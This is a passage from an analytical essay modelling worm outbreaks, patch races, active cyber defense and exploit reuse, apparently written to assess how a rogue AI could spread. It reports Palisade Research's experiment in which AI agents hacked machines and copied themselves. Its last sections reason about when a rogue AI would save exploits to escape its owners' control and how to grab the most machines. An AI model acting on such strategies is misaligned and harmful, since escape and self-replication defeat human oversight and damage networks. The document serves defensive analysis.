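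The two factors make outbreaks slower and smaller, but they don't make the attacker's starting strength more important. Both depend on how far the worm has already spread, so the human response also comes later when the worm starts on fewer machines. In an example with a million hosts, a worm starts on one host and has an early growth rate of 0.75 per time unit. The number of infected machines peaks at time 29. Starting on 100 hosts would therefore move the peak up to about time 23 and barely change its height.

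### How much time a larger population buys

To see what a larger number of targets is worth, take the logistic curve again, with N vulnerable hosts, I₀ of them compromised at the start, and a growth rate of r while targets are plentiful. On this curve the ratio of compromised to uncompromised hosts grows exponentially at rate r throughout the outbreak. It starts at I₀/(N − I₀) and reaches 1 when half of the hosts have fallen. The time this takes is

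t = ln((N − I₀)/I₀) / r

If I₀ is small compared with N, multiplying N by ten adds ln 10/r, or about 2.3/r, to this time. The added time is 1.3 hours at Code Red's growth rate of 1.8 per hour, and 28 seconds at Slammer's early rate. In general, a tenfold larger population gives the defenders as much extra time as the attacker takes to double 3.3 times. Each further tenfold increase adds the same amount. Under the square law, by contrast, a force with ten times the numbers has 100 times the strength.

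Slowing the attacker helps the defender much more than having more hosts. A worm with Code Red's growth rate that starts on one machine takes about 7.1 hours to infect half of 360,000 hosts. With ten times as many hosts, it would take 8.4 hours. *Internet Quarantine* describes a proposal to limit how often each machine can contact new addresses, which could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every machine had the limit. With the full tenfold slowdown, the worm would take 71 hours to infect half of the original 360,000 hosts.

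The formula assumes that a larger population leaves the growth rate unchanged. That is reasonable for an attacker who already has a list of targets and needs a certain time to break into each one. But Code Red tried addresses at random, so its growth rate was proportional to the number of vulnerable hosts. With 3.6 million vulnerable hosts, its growth rate would have been about 18 per hour, and it would have infected half of them in about 50 minutes. Extra machines with the same flaw therefore leave defenders worse off against this kind of worm.

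Luck also affects the timing. *Internet Quarantine* simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours the average outbreak had reached 55 percent of the vulnerable hosts, but the fastest 5 percent of outbreaks had reached more than 80 percent, because a worm that gets a few early hits keeps its head start. Zou and colleagues saw almost no variation between their 100 runs, because their simulated worm starts on ten machines and each copy finds its early targets at fixed intervals.

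### The race between worm and patch

An extra 1.3 hours helps only if defenders can patch many machines in that time. Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, compared two ways of distributing an existing patch. In the first, a fixed group of servers distributes it at a steady rate. They think Code Red's victims probably got their patches this way, at a rate that works out to about 14,000 machines an hour. At that rate, infections in their model peak at roughly 230,000 after about seven and a half hours, close to the measurements, and the worm takes about 25 hours to die out. Faster servers barely change the peak unless they can patch a large part of the network in the time the worm needs for one infection.

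In the other method, every host that has the patch passes it on, as in Schramm and Gaver's model of a fighting force. Shakkottai and Srikant simulated a network of 360,000 hosts with Code Red's growth rate, starting with 25 infected hosts and 10 patched ones. When the patch's growth rate equaled the worm's, infections peaked at about 110,000. When it was twice the worm's, they peaked at about 1,800, and the outbreak ended in just over five hours.

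For c = 2, their formula for the peak comes to

peak ≈ 0.38 × I₀ × √(N/P₀)

where P₀ is the number of hosts that have the patch at the start. Here the attacker's starting strength matters a great deal, because ten times as many infected hosts at the start means ten times as many at the peak. A smaller start gives the patch time to reach machines before the worm does.

The same formula shows why a late start makes the outbreak worse. While the defenders prepare the patch, the worm multiplies by ten every 1.3 hours, and the number of machines infected by the time of the release becomes the new I₀. Solving Shakkottai and Srikant's equations for a patch released 1.3 hours late gives a peak of about 17,000 infected machines, up from 1,800 with no delay. A delay of 2.6 hours gives a peak of about 108,000, or 30 percent of the network.

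Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, studied a network divided into smaller networks, each with its own patch server, and found that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each susceptible host fetches the patch at rate m per hour. If we ignore hosts the worm reaches first, a share e^(−mt) is still susceptible after t hours, so the worm's growth rate falls from r to r × e^(−mt). Integrating that rate over the whole outbreak gives r/m, so the initial infections are multiplied by e^(r/m).

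At Code Red's speed, each initial infection becomes about 20 if hosts wait an average of 1 hour and 40 minutes for the patch. Doubling the wait squares the multiplier, to about 400. Vojnovic and Ganesh later stressed that even "dumb" worms, which guess addresses at random, require very fast patching. They considered automatic patching feasible, provided something limits how fast infected machines can probe for others.

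All of these calculations start with a finished patch. *Internet Quarantine* estimates that designing, developing and testing one takes days, which is far too slow for a worm that is already spreading. The paper presents automatic filters that block a worm's traffic as more promising, but its simulations suggested that they would have to react within minutes and cover nearly all internet paths.

Defenders also have to notice the attack. Soper and Merl (2011), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Compromised Networks*, distinguish undiscovered compromised machines from those awaiting removal. In one of their examples, a compromised machine infects another every two time units at first. It stays hidden for ten time units on average and takes another four to remove, so it infects seven others. Removing machines immediately after discovery would reduce that number to five. Halving the time to discovery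 instead would reduce it to four and a half.

### AI agents that copy themselves

Code Red and Slammer each relied on one flaw, so patching that flaw protected a host. An AI agent that finds its own way into each machine would be harder to stop, because a machine that is safe from one exploit may be open to another. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a security research lab, showed that language models can spread this way on a test network. The agent had to break into another computer through a flaw in a web application, then install and run a copy of a language model with the same instructions. The copy could then attack the next computer. Palisade tested four classes of vulnerability and didn't tell the agent which one a target had.

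Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reports that this is said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. The success rates differed widely between models:

| Model doing the hacking | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 5 or 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
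| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

Anyone can download the Qwen models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so these models could copy themselves. Claude and GPT can't access their own weights, so Palisade had them install a Qwen model instead. In one run described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Qwen3.6-27B moved from the United States to Canada, Finland and India and left a working copy in each country. Successful hops took about 50 minutes on average.

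Palisade also built a simulator that chains such hops, using the measured times and success rates. With Opus 4.6's results, the simulation produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That implies the number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes, a growth rate of 0.79 per hour, which is less than half of Code Red's. At this rate, a tenfold larger population of targets would give defenders about 2.9 more hours.

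The 13,000 depends heavily on the success rate. Suppose every attempt takes 45 minutes, so each machine can make 16 attempts in twelve hours. With a success rate of 81 percent, the number of compromised machines multiplies by 1.81 in each round and reaches about 13,000, as in the simulator. With 33 percent it reaches about 96, and with 6 percent two or three. Defenses that stop most but not all attempts would therefore greatly reduce the number of compromised machines in the first day, although the growth would still be exponential. To stop the growth at the simulator's rate, defenders would have to find and clean compromised machines within about an hour and a quarter on average.

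Real success rates would probably be much lower than Palisade's. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the researchers made the target systems vulnerable on purpose. The agents also knew which machines to attack. Outside the laboratory, The Decoder reports, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with processors powerful enough to run a copy, and Palisade's researchers expect well-protected systems to stop most attempts immediately.

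The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers call its result an upper limit. If only 10,000 suitable machines were within reach, growth would slow sharply after a few thousand, as in any logistic curve. Applying Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate to the whole chain is also a problem, because the copies Opus installed were Qwen models, which succeeded in at most a third of attempts. To sustain 81 percent, the copies would need to be as capable as Opus, so an agent would first have to steal the weights of Opus or a similar model.

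Palisade instructed the agents to replicate, so the experiment measured their ability to replicate, not their inclination. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about an AI going rogue on its own. This is a good reason to doubt that an outbreak will start with an AI's own decision, but it doesn't affect how fast the copies would spread if a rogue AI or a criminal started one.

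Developers have released stronger models since May 2026, so 81 percent probably understates what the best current models would achieve on the same test. Their performance against a well-defended network is harder to predict, because AI is also improving defenses. According to The Decoder, models such as Mythos were already finding thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, and defenders can use such findings to patch their systems. Palisade expects AI agents to eventually do most of the work on both sides. In its experiment, they worked only for the attacker, and nobody tried to retake a compromised machine.

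## The two-way contest view: machines convert each other

Nobody fought back in Palisade's experiment, but defenders can retake machines, and their tools can spread too. In August 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. If secure machines can clean compromised ones while compromised machines capture secure ones, the outcome depends on whether the attacker takes machines faster than it loses them. In some versions of this contest the side with the majority wins, while in others a majority only delays defeat.

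The patches in Schramm and Gaver's battle model also spread themselves, but a patched unit is permanently immune. In two-way models, the attacker can retake a cleaned machine.

### How neighboring machines flip each other

In *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics*, Xu, Lu and Li (2013) built what they describe as the first mathematical model of active defense. In this kind of defense, defensive software spreads from machine to machine like a worm and cleans the compromised ones it finds. Each machine in the model is either secure (vulnerable, but under the defenders' control) or compromised. Only its neighbors, the machines directly connected to it, can change its state.

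Let y be the share of a machine's neighbors that are secure. If the machine is compromised, it becomes secure at rate f(y). If it is secure, it becomes compromised at rate 1 − f(y). Xu and colleagues call f the combat-power function. In effect, the two sides fight over each machine once per time unit on average, and the defenders win with probability f(y). They always win if all the neighbors are secure and always lose if none are. Writing q for the probability that the machine is secure,

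dq/dt = f(y)(1 − q) − [1 − f(y)]q = f(y) − q

In a well-mixed network, where every machine can reach every other, q and y both equal x, the share of all machines that the defenders hold. The equation becomes

dx/dt = f(x) − x

The defenders' share of machines therefore grows whenever their chance of winning a machine is higher than that share. Xu and colleagues distinguish four types of function by the shares at which this is true.

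| Type | Combat-power function | Example | Outcome in a well-mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold | Threshold at 1/3 | Defenders win everything from above the threshold and lose everything from below it |
| II | S-shaped, crossing x at a threshold | 2x² up to 1/2, then −2x² + 4x − 1 | Same as Type I |
| III | Above x everywhere between 0 and 1 | √x | Defenders win everything from any foothold |
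| IV | Below x everywhere between 0 and 1 | x² | Attacker wins everything from any foothold |

In Types I and II neither side is superior, and the starting shares decide the contest. Xu and colleagues simulated a Type I contest with the threshold at one third. Defenders cleaned the whole network when they started with 40 percent of the machines and lost it when they started with 20 percent. Above the threshold the defenders' share x follows dx/dt = 1 − x, so the compromised share falls from 60 percent to 1 percent in about 4.1 time units. Defenders just below the threshold should clean enough machines by hand to get above it before they release their software.

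A superior defender (Type III) doesn't need a majority. With the function √x, defenders who hold 2 percent of the machines regain half of them in about 2.2 time units. Even after losing every machine, they could recover by cleaning a few by hand and letting the software clean the rest. Xu and colleagues suggest that such superiority could deter attacks. The function √x favors defenders heavily, since it lets those with 1 percent of the machines win 10 percent of the fights, but a far smaller advantage leads to the same result more slowly.

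### Power in proportion to numbers

Lu, Xu and Yi (2016), in *Optimizing Active Cyber Defense*, start from the simplest two-way contest. While targets are plentiful, each secure machine cleans compromised ones at rate b, and each compromised machine captures secure ones at rate a. In a well-mixed network this gives

dx/dt = bx(1 − x) − a(1 − x)x = (b − a)x(1 − x)

This is the logistic equation again, with the difference between the two rates as the growth rate. The side with the higher rate wins from any starting share. If the rates are equal, the shares stay constant.

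Suppose the attacker has an edge of 0.1 (a − b = 0.1) and holds 1 percent of the machines. The ratio of compromised to secure machines starts at 1/99 and grows at a rate of 0.1, so the attacker holds half of the machines after

t = ln 99/0.1 ≈ 46 time units

If it starts with 0.1 percent, it needs about 69. As in a one-way epidemic, a larger majority only delays the defeat.

Defenders can make that delay much longer by retaking machines. A worm with Code Red's growth rate of 1.8 per hour would go from 1 percent of the machines to half in about 2.6 hours if nobody resisted. If defenders retook machines at 1.7 per hour, the same spread would take 46 hours, and at 1.9 per hour they would drive the worm out.

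The equation leaves out luck, which matters when one side has only a few machines. Both terms contain the product x(1 − x), so whenever a machine changes hands, the chance that the attacker gained it is a/(a + b), whatever share of the machines each side holds. The contest is therefore like a series of bets at fixed odds. In a large network, an attacker that starts with n machines and has the higher rate loses them all with probability (b/a)ⁿ. If its rate is 10 percent higher than the defenders', it has a 9 percent chance of winning when it starts with one machine, 61 percent with ten and 99 percent with fifty. Defenders with the lower rate can therefore still win if they catch an intrusion while it involves only a few machines.

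### When a majority protects itself

In Lu and colleagues' equation, a side with twice as many machines wins fights twice as fast. *Active Cyber Defense Dynamics Exhibiting Rich Phenomena* (Zheng, Lu and Xu, 2016) allows each side's power to depend in almost any way on the shares of machines the two sides hold. How power depends on those shares determines how much a majority is worth.

Suppose, for example, that it takes two machines working together to clean or capture a third. Each side's rate then depends on the square of its share:

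dx/dt = bx²(1 − x) − a(1 − x)²x = x(1 − x)[bx − a(1 − x)]

The defenders gain ground if bx > a(1 − x), meaning their effectiveness times their numbers exceeds the attacker's. This is Lanchester's linear law. If each fight takes three machines working together, the condition becomes bx² > a(1 − x)², which is the square law. Defenders with a ten-to-one lead would beat an attacker up to ten times as effective under the linear law and up to 100 times as effective under the square law. When power is only proportional to numbers, the same lead can't make up for any disadvantage.

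A side's power might also grow more slowly than its number of machines, perhaps because extra machines duplicate each other's work. If each side's rate depends on the square root of its share, neither side wins outright. An attacker twice as effective as the defenders would settle at 80 percent of the machines.

For worms, the attacker's power is proportional to its numbers, at least early on, because a single server infected with Code Red could infect the next one without help. Zheng and colleagues give a condition for a fully secure network to survive a small intrusion. Put simply, a lone compromised machine surrounded by secure ones must lose control to the defenders faster than it captures others. If it took two compromised machines working together to capture another, a lone intruder would capture nothing and the network would always survive.

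Defenders are more likely to need each other's help. They might, for instance, have to compare reports from several machines to work out which ones are lying. If cleaning takes two machines and capturing takes one, the equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(bx − a)

and the defenders need a share of more than a/b. If they clean 1.5 times as fast as the attacker captures, they have to hold at least two thirds of the machines. If they clean more slowly than the attacker captures, even 99 percent isn't enough. In this version a majority keeps the defenders' cleaning rate high, but it can't compensate for tools that are too slow to begin with.

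### Which machines the majority consists of

Real networks are not well mixed. Xu and colleagues compared random and power-law networks. In a random network, every pair of machines is equally likely to be connected, so most machines have similar numbers of neighbors, and it makes little difference which ones the defenders hold at the start. In a power-law network, a few machines have a great many connections and most have few, so the defenders benefit a lot from starting with the well-connected ones.

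In a contest with a threshold, defenders need a large enough share of the connections. Suppose that the number of machines with k connections is proportional to 1/k² and that the best-connected machine has 60 times as many connections as the least connected. The best-connected 11 percent of machines then have half of all the connections. If the threshold is one half, defenders who hold slightly more than this 11 percent can win the network. An attacker that captures those machines first can win even if defenders hold nearly all of the other 89 percent.

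Simulations broadly agreed with the formula. With the threshold at one half, defenders on a random network won with 52 percent of the connections and lost with 45 percent. On a power-law network they won with 45 percent and lost with 35 percent, so the formula somewhat overstated the share they needed. In most of the other simulations, a defender weaker than the attacker needed a larger share than the formula gives. The error shrank as machines had more connections.

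A network made of tight clusters can end in a stalemate. Suppose every machine has 95 percent of its connections inside its own cluster and the threshold is again one half. In a cluster where the defenders hold 60 percent of the machines, at least 57 percent of each machine's neighbors are secure (0.60 × 0.95), so the defenders take the cluster. Where the attacker holds 60 percent, it takes the cluster by the same arithmetic. Each side then keeps its clusters, even if the other side holds more machines in total.

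### Why cleaning machines one by one favors the attacker

Most existing defense is reactive. Antivirus software on a machine cleans that machine and no other. Xu and colleagues argue that this puts defenders at a disadvantage, because the network multiplies the attack but not the cure. They describe reactive defense with an epidemic model in which cleaned machines can be reinfected. The infection is certain to die out if

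λ < (chance of cleaning per step)/(chance of infecting a given neighbor per step)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections, roughly the number of connections per machine. If a compromised machine has a 20 percent chance of a cleanup in each step and a 1 percent chance of infecting each vulnerable neighbor, λ has to be below 20. In a network with 40 connections per machine, the infection can persist. Adding connections makes matters worse for the defenders, since their antivirus software works no faster. In the active model λ plays no part in the results, and Xu and colleagues conclude that active defense removes the disadvantage.

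Part of the contrast comes from the models' setup. In the active model, whether a machine changes sides depends on the share of its neighbors on each side, so the number of connections cancels out. In the reactive model, the infection rate depends on the number of compromised neighbors. If it depended on their share, extra connections wouldn't help the attacker there either.

The argument still works if both sides benefit from having more machines. With k connections per machine, the proportional equation becomes dx/dt = k(b − a)x(1 − x), so extra connections speed up the contest without changing the winner. Under reactive defense, however, extra connections can make an infection persist when it would otherwise die out.

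The burden of running active defense can also make the starting share important, even when power is proportional to numbers. Lu and colleagues model a defender who incurs a penalty for every compromised machine and another for running defensive software at full power. In one of their examples, defenders with less than about 15 percent of the machines should stop relying on active defense alone. Those with more should fight at full power until they reach about 85 percent, then do just enough to stay there. Tolerating a 15 percent loss would be reckless if a rogue AI could regroup on those machines, but the limits depend on the penalty for a compromised machine. If that penalty were ten times as large, they would move to about 1 percent and 99 percent.

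### When two infections compete

Biologists and network scientists have studied a related contest, in which two infections compete for the same hosts but neither can evict the other. Each has to wait for a host to recover. This describes defensive software that keeps an intruder out while it is running but can't remove one that is already there. Prakash, Beutel and colleagues (2012), in *Winner Takes All*, write the equations for N fully connected hosts as

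dI₁/dt = β₁(N − I₁ − I₂)I₁ − δ₁I₁

dI₂/dt = β₂(N − I₁ − I₂)I₂ − δ₂I₂

Here I₁ and I₂ are the numbers of hosts with each infection, and β and δ are the rates of spread and recovery. Recovered hosts have no immunity.

Prakash and colleagues proved that on any connected network, the stronger of two competing infections drives the weaker one out completely, provided the stronger one could survive alone. Each infection grows only while the number of free hosts is above its epidemic threshold, δ/β. The stronger infection has the lower threshold, so it keeps growing after the weaker one has started to shrink.

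In one of their simulations, with 1,000 hosts, the stronger infection needs 167 free hosts to sustain itself and the weaker one needs 250. Alone, the weaker infection would settle at 750 hosts. When the two compete, the stronger one reduces the number of free hosts to 167, which is too few to sustain the weaker one. Starting numbers affect the final balance only if the two infections are exactly equal in strength.

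Prakash and colleagues also point to Facebook, which overtook Myspace in web searches despite Myspace's head start. The three pairs of products they chose are weak evidence for the theorem, and they themselves mention a counterexample, the long coexistence of Windows and Mac OS. They suggest several explanations for such cases:

- Some hosts may favor the weaker competitor, which gives it a niche.
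- The network may consist of parts with so few links between them that the contest takes a very long time.
- The two competitors may be so close in strength that neither wins soon.

Both infections can also survive if having one only partly protects a host from the other. According to *Interacting viruses in networks*, the weaker one then persists as long as the competition is below a critical level. In *Competing epidemics on complex networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2011), by contrast, infection with either disease permanently protects a host from both. Hosts never become available again, and the relative growth rates determine which disease dominates.

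The theorem assumes that both infections spread over the same connections. Ye, Anderson and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes*. They prove that for almost any network used by one infection, there is a network for the other on which either can win, depending on where each starts. One of their examples is based on commuting between 107 Italian provinces. Both infections can also survive when their networks differ, particularly if the best-connected hosts in one are not the best-connected in the other.

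Attackers and defenders will often use different networks, because an attacker can go wherever it finds a vulnerable machine, while a defender usually has to stay on machines it is allowed to touch. Zheng and colleagues therefore give the two sides separate networks in their model of active defense. They find that some of these contests are chaotic, so nobody could accurately predict their course from measurements of the starting state.

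### Welchia against Blaster

On July 16, 2003, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that Blaster later used. Blaster appeared on August 11. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every nine minutes, and it passed 100,000 within a week. Welchia followed on August 18. Naraine (2003) reported in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* that it entered through the same flaw and also through a second one in Microsoft's web server.

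Welchia repaired the machines it infected by downloading and installing the fix from Microsoft's website, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*. But when many computers on one corporate network did this at once, the traffic brought the network down.

The best-documented victim is the Navy-Marine Corps Intranet. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 computers nearly stopped. The Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software, but that update didn't recognize Welchia, the worm meant to remove Blaster, which infected thousands of machines.

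Navy official Chris Christopher told Route Fifty that the network stayed up, but Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) called the episode the network's first serious shutdown. At the State Department, Welchia slowed communications "to a crawl", according to a spokeswoman quoted in Internet News' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*.

Welchia explains little of Blaster's decline. Blaster's activity began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak and then halved about every 12 hours for four days, all before Welchia existed. Welchia also failed to eliminate Blaster, which was still trying to spread from machines on roughly 90,000 small networks in August and September 2004.

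Nicholas Weaver (2003), who had helped derive the growth curve for Code Red, wrote to a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. One technical objection is that a defensive worm uses up network capacity just as a hostile one does. The two-way equations all leave this out, so a higher cleaning rate always helps the defenders in them. On a real network, the cleaning traffic can do the damage the defenders wanted to prevent.

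Another objection is that a worm installs its patch without testing it. When Welchia arrived, the Navy had Microsoft's patch but was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. Christopher later wished the Navy had released the patch two days sooner. That judgment concerned one patch on one network, and a worm's author can't make it for every machine the worm enters.

The legal objection is that breaking into a computer without its owner's permission is a crime in many countries, even if the intruder means well. Striking back at the source of an attack raises the same problem, since the attacking machine often belongs to another victim.

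Zheng and colleagues reply that defenders can avoid most of this by keeping the software inside their own networks. A company's computers would run defensive code only if their hardware verified its digital signature, and the company's firewall would stop the code from leaving. The software would clean compromised machines without breaking into secure ones. Defenders could also limit its speed and test its patches first, which the owners of the networks that Welchia entered uninvited could not do.

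This answers the legal objection fairly well but has two weaknesses. A signature proves to a machine that the code is genuine, but it can't make a compromised machine run that code. To retake a machine if the attacker resists, the defenders need some control that the attacker can't switch off, such as a way to restart the machine remotely from clean software. Also, if the attacker steals the signing key, it gains a way into every machine that trusts the key.

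The boundary also gives the attacker a refuge. The defenders may clean machines inside their own networks faster than the attacker captures them, but their cleaning rate is zero on vulnerable machines outside, where they have no right to act. The attacker can spread among those outside machines as in a one-way epidemic and keep sending attacks across the boundary.

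## Are exploits used up when they are used?

An attacker that keeps sending attacks across the boundary needs exploits that still work. The epidemic and two-way models assume that exploits keep working however often they are used, but many writers on cyberweapons assume that each exploit works only once. If those writers are right, an attacker facing millions of defended machines would run out of exploits long before it ran out of targets, and the defenders' numbers alone would protect them.

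### Why an exploit might work only once

An exploit works only while the flaw it targets exists, and using it gives the victim a chance to find and remove that flaw. Hall (2017), in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, lists the steps involved. The victim must notice the attack, identify the flaw, and analyze the malicious code to learn how to recognize it. Someone, usually the software's maker, must then write and test a patch, and the owner of every affected machine must install it. The attacker can reuse the exploit on machines that remain unpatched.

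In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets therefore calls cyberweapons transitory, meaning that they can do harm only for a limited time. That time varies greatly, depending on the flaw, how the attacker gets in, the payload (the part of the code that does the damage), and who is attacking whom. Hall, summarizing this work, notes that a payload that shuts down a whole system attracts attention at once, while a spying tool may go unnoticed for a long time. Attacking more targets also makes early discovery more likely.

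*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes two attacks that differed widely in how long they went undetected. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, sped the machines up in short bursts and hid the change from the control panel, and it avoided detection for 17 months. An attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days.

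The Aramco attackers revealed their method almost immediately, as the ammunition view would predict. But by then they had used it on 30,000 machines, far more than a single shell could hit.

### One flaw, two worldwide attacks

An exploit keeps working after it is discovered if people are slow to patch. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for several flaws in the Windows service that shares files and printers over a network. A month later, somebody published EternalBlue, an exploit for those flaws. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. On June 27, NotPetya (Hall calls it Petya) used the same exploit against large companies in several countries.

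WannaCry's exploit was not used up in the first attack, as ammunition would have been. Although WannaCry had been in the news all over the world, NotPetya used the same exploit 46 days later and still found plenty of unpatched machines. A scan on July 12 found another 50,000 systems on the internet with the flaw.

Hall's other examples also show a long tail of neglected machines. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, put 600,000 websites at risk when its discoverers announced it in April 2014. A patch came out at the same time. Two months later, half of the sites had installed it, but a search in January 2017 still found about 200,000 vulnerable devices. If the number had kept halving every two months, fewer than ten would have been left.

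Some owners delay patching because updates interrupt work and occasionally break things. Many people switch off automatic updates for this reason, and some organizations test each patch before installing it. Other owners have no patch to install. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014, but about 7 percent of computer users still had it in 2017. Microsoft released an XP patch for the EternalBlue flaws only on the day WannaCry struck.

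These cases mostly involve careless owners, and an exploit loses its value much sooner against careful ones. A rogue AI would most want machines with powerful processors, and the companies that run large data centers probably patch faster than the average school or small business. An attacker usually needs a zero-day exploit to get into a host whose owner patches promptly, and using that exploit could expose it and lead to a patch.

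### When to use a secret exploit

Axelrod and Iliev built a simple model of this decision. An attacker has one exploit and learns each year what is at stake that year, but not what will be at stake later. The exploit's stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't. S is zero if exploits are like ammunition, and equals P if they are like ideas, because using an idea doesn't make it less likely to work again.

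Let s be this year's stakes, V the value of owning a working exploit, and w the discount factor, which is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. Using the exploit brings in s now and leaves the attacker with a working exploit next year with probability S, so it is worth s + wSV in total. Waiting is worth wPV. The attacker should therefore use the exploit if

s > w(P − S)V

The right side is the future value that the attacker gives up, on average, by exposing the exploit.

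V itself depends on how choosy the attacker is. Suppose it uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach a threshold T, and let G(T) be the average stakes in those years. Then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + Pr(s < T) × wPV

If the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that they reach T is 1 − T, and their average when they do is (1 + T)/2. Solving for V gives

V = (1 − T²) / (2 × [1 − wP + w(P − S)(1 − T)])

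At the best threshold, using the exploit and waiting are worth the same, so T = w(P − S)V. If w and P are both 0.9 and a single use always destroys the exploit, these two equations give a threshold of about 0.51 and a value of about 0.63, so the attacker lets about half of its opportunities pass. If, with the same w and P, use doesn't lower the exploit's chance of surviving, the threshold is zero. The attacker then uses the exploit every year for as long as it lasts, and its value is 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63.

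Real exploits fall between these extremes. As a benchmark for stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks with zero-day exploits. If the rate of discovery is constant, an exploit would have about a 31 percent chance of surviving a year of use. With S at 0.31, the value is about 0.83 and the threshold about 0.44, much closer to the ammunition case than to the other extreme. The benchmark is rough because the study behind it found only 18 zero-day flaws.

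Rare but very important events make waiting more attractive. In one version of the model, a die roll sets the stakes at 1 to 6. With P at 0.8, S at 0.4 and w at 0.9, the attacker should use the exploit on a roll of three or more. If the six payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker should wait for a four or more. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low. A rogue AI that expected one decisive chance to escape its owners' control would have good reason to save its exploits for it, so a long quiet period wouldn't show that it had no exploits.

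Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes are defined too vaguely to be useful and that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's. They add that the model does not explicitly include what an attacker loses when the victim finds out. In their own model, if gains and losses stay constant, the attacker should strike at once or never, because waiting only lets the exploit decay.

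Their point about losses is especially important for a rogue AI. If exposure costs the attacker D on average, it should use the exploit only if

s > w(P − S)V + D

A government whose exploit becomes known still has its other exploits and its computers. A rogue AI that reveals itself could lose all of its machines, so D might be many times the value of any single exploit. In that case, it would wait longer than a government would before using an exploit. But in an open conflict the AI has already been revealed, so D no longer applies and it has much less reason to save its exploits.

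### One host or ten thousand

The model treats use as a yes-or-no choice, although an attacker also chooses how many hosts to attack. Suppose that each host it attacks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the exploit away, that the stakes are the same for every host, and that fresh targets are always available. Attacking n hosts at once multiplies the gain by n, but the exploit's stealth falls to P × 0.999ⁿ. With w and P at 0.9 again, the results are:

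| Hosts attacked at each use | Chance that the exploit survives a year with a use | Threshold per host | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 0.15 | 191 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.43 | 846 |
| 10,000 | Below 0.01% | 0.51 | 6,303 |

An attacker that wants as many machines as possible, as a rogue AI in need of computing power might, does best by hitting everything at once. This is certain to use up the exploit, but the first use is so large that losing the chance of a second hardly matters. A spy interested in a dozen particular computers does better to stay quiet and make the exploit last.

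### How long exploits used to last

The best historical data come from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit and its flaw remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter stayed unknown for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years.

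In a typical year, outsiders also discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile, and over the full 14 years they discovered 40 percent. An average life of 6.9 years, with a constant rate of loss, implies a yearly persistence P of roughly 0.87, and the 5.7 percent figure implies roughly 0.94. The value of 0.9 in the calculations above was therefore realistic for its time.

Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap was small partly because private exploit developers and public bug hunters looked for different flaws with different tools. They found no feature of a flaw that predicted how long it would last. Exploits bought from outside suppliers had a much shorter average life of 1.4 years.

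In *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Smeets explains that buying exploits is risky because a seller may offer the same one to several customers, none of whom can know how carefully the others will use it. Each customer then has a reason to use the exploit quickly, before another exposes it.

Intelligence agencies treated their best exploits as scarce. Smeets describes FOXACID, a tool the US National Security Agency built to match exploits to targets. It saved the most valuable exploits for the most important targets and used less valuable ones where detection was likely. He adds that even mature agencies rely mainly on exploits for flaws already public.

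Exploits were also scarce because they took labor to make. In the RAND data, the median time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, estimates that the full effort to develop an exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of engineering and research. Her figure is higher partly because it includes finding the flaw, and partly because attackers now often have to chain several exploits to get into a modern system.

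A chain of exploits is less persistent than its parts. If each of four exploits has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four last is only 66 percent. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day exploits, so Axelrod and Iliev think its makers were under pressure to use it soon.

Rediscovery was becoming more common by 2025. According to DeSombre Bernsen, this is because most of the world uses products from a small number of companies, so many researchers study the same code. She concludes that governments can almost never be sure that an exploit is theirs alone.

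### What AI has changed so far

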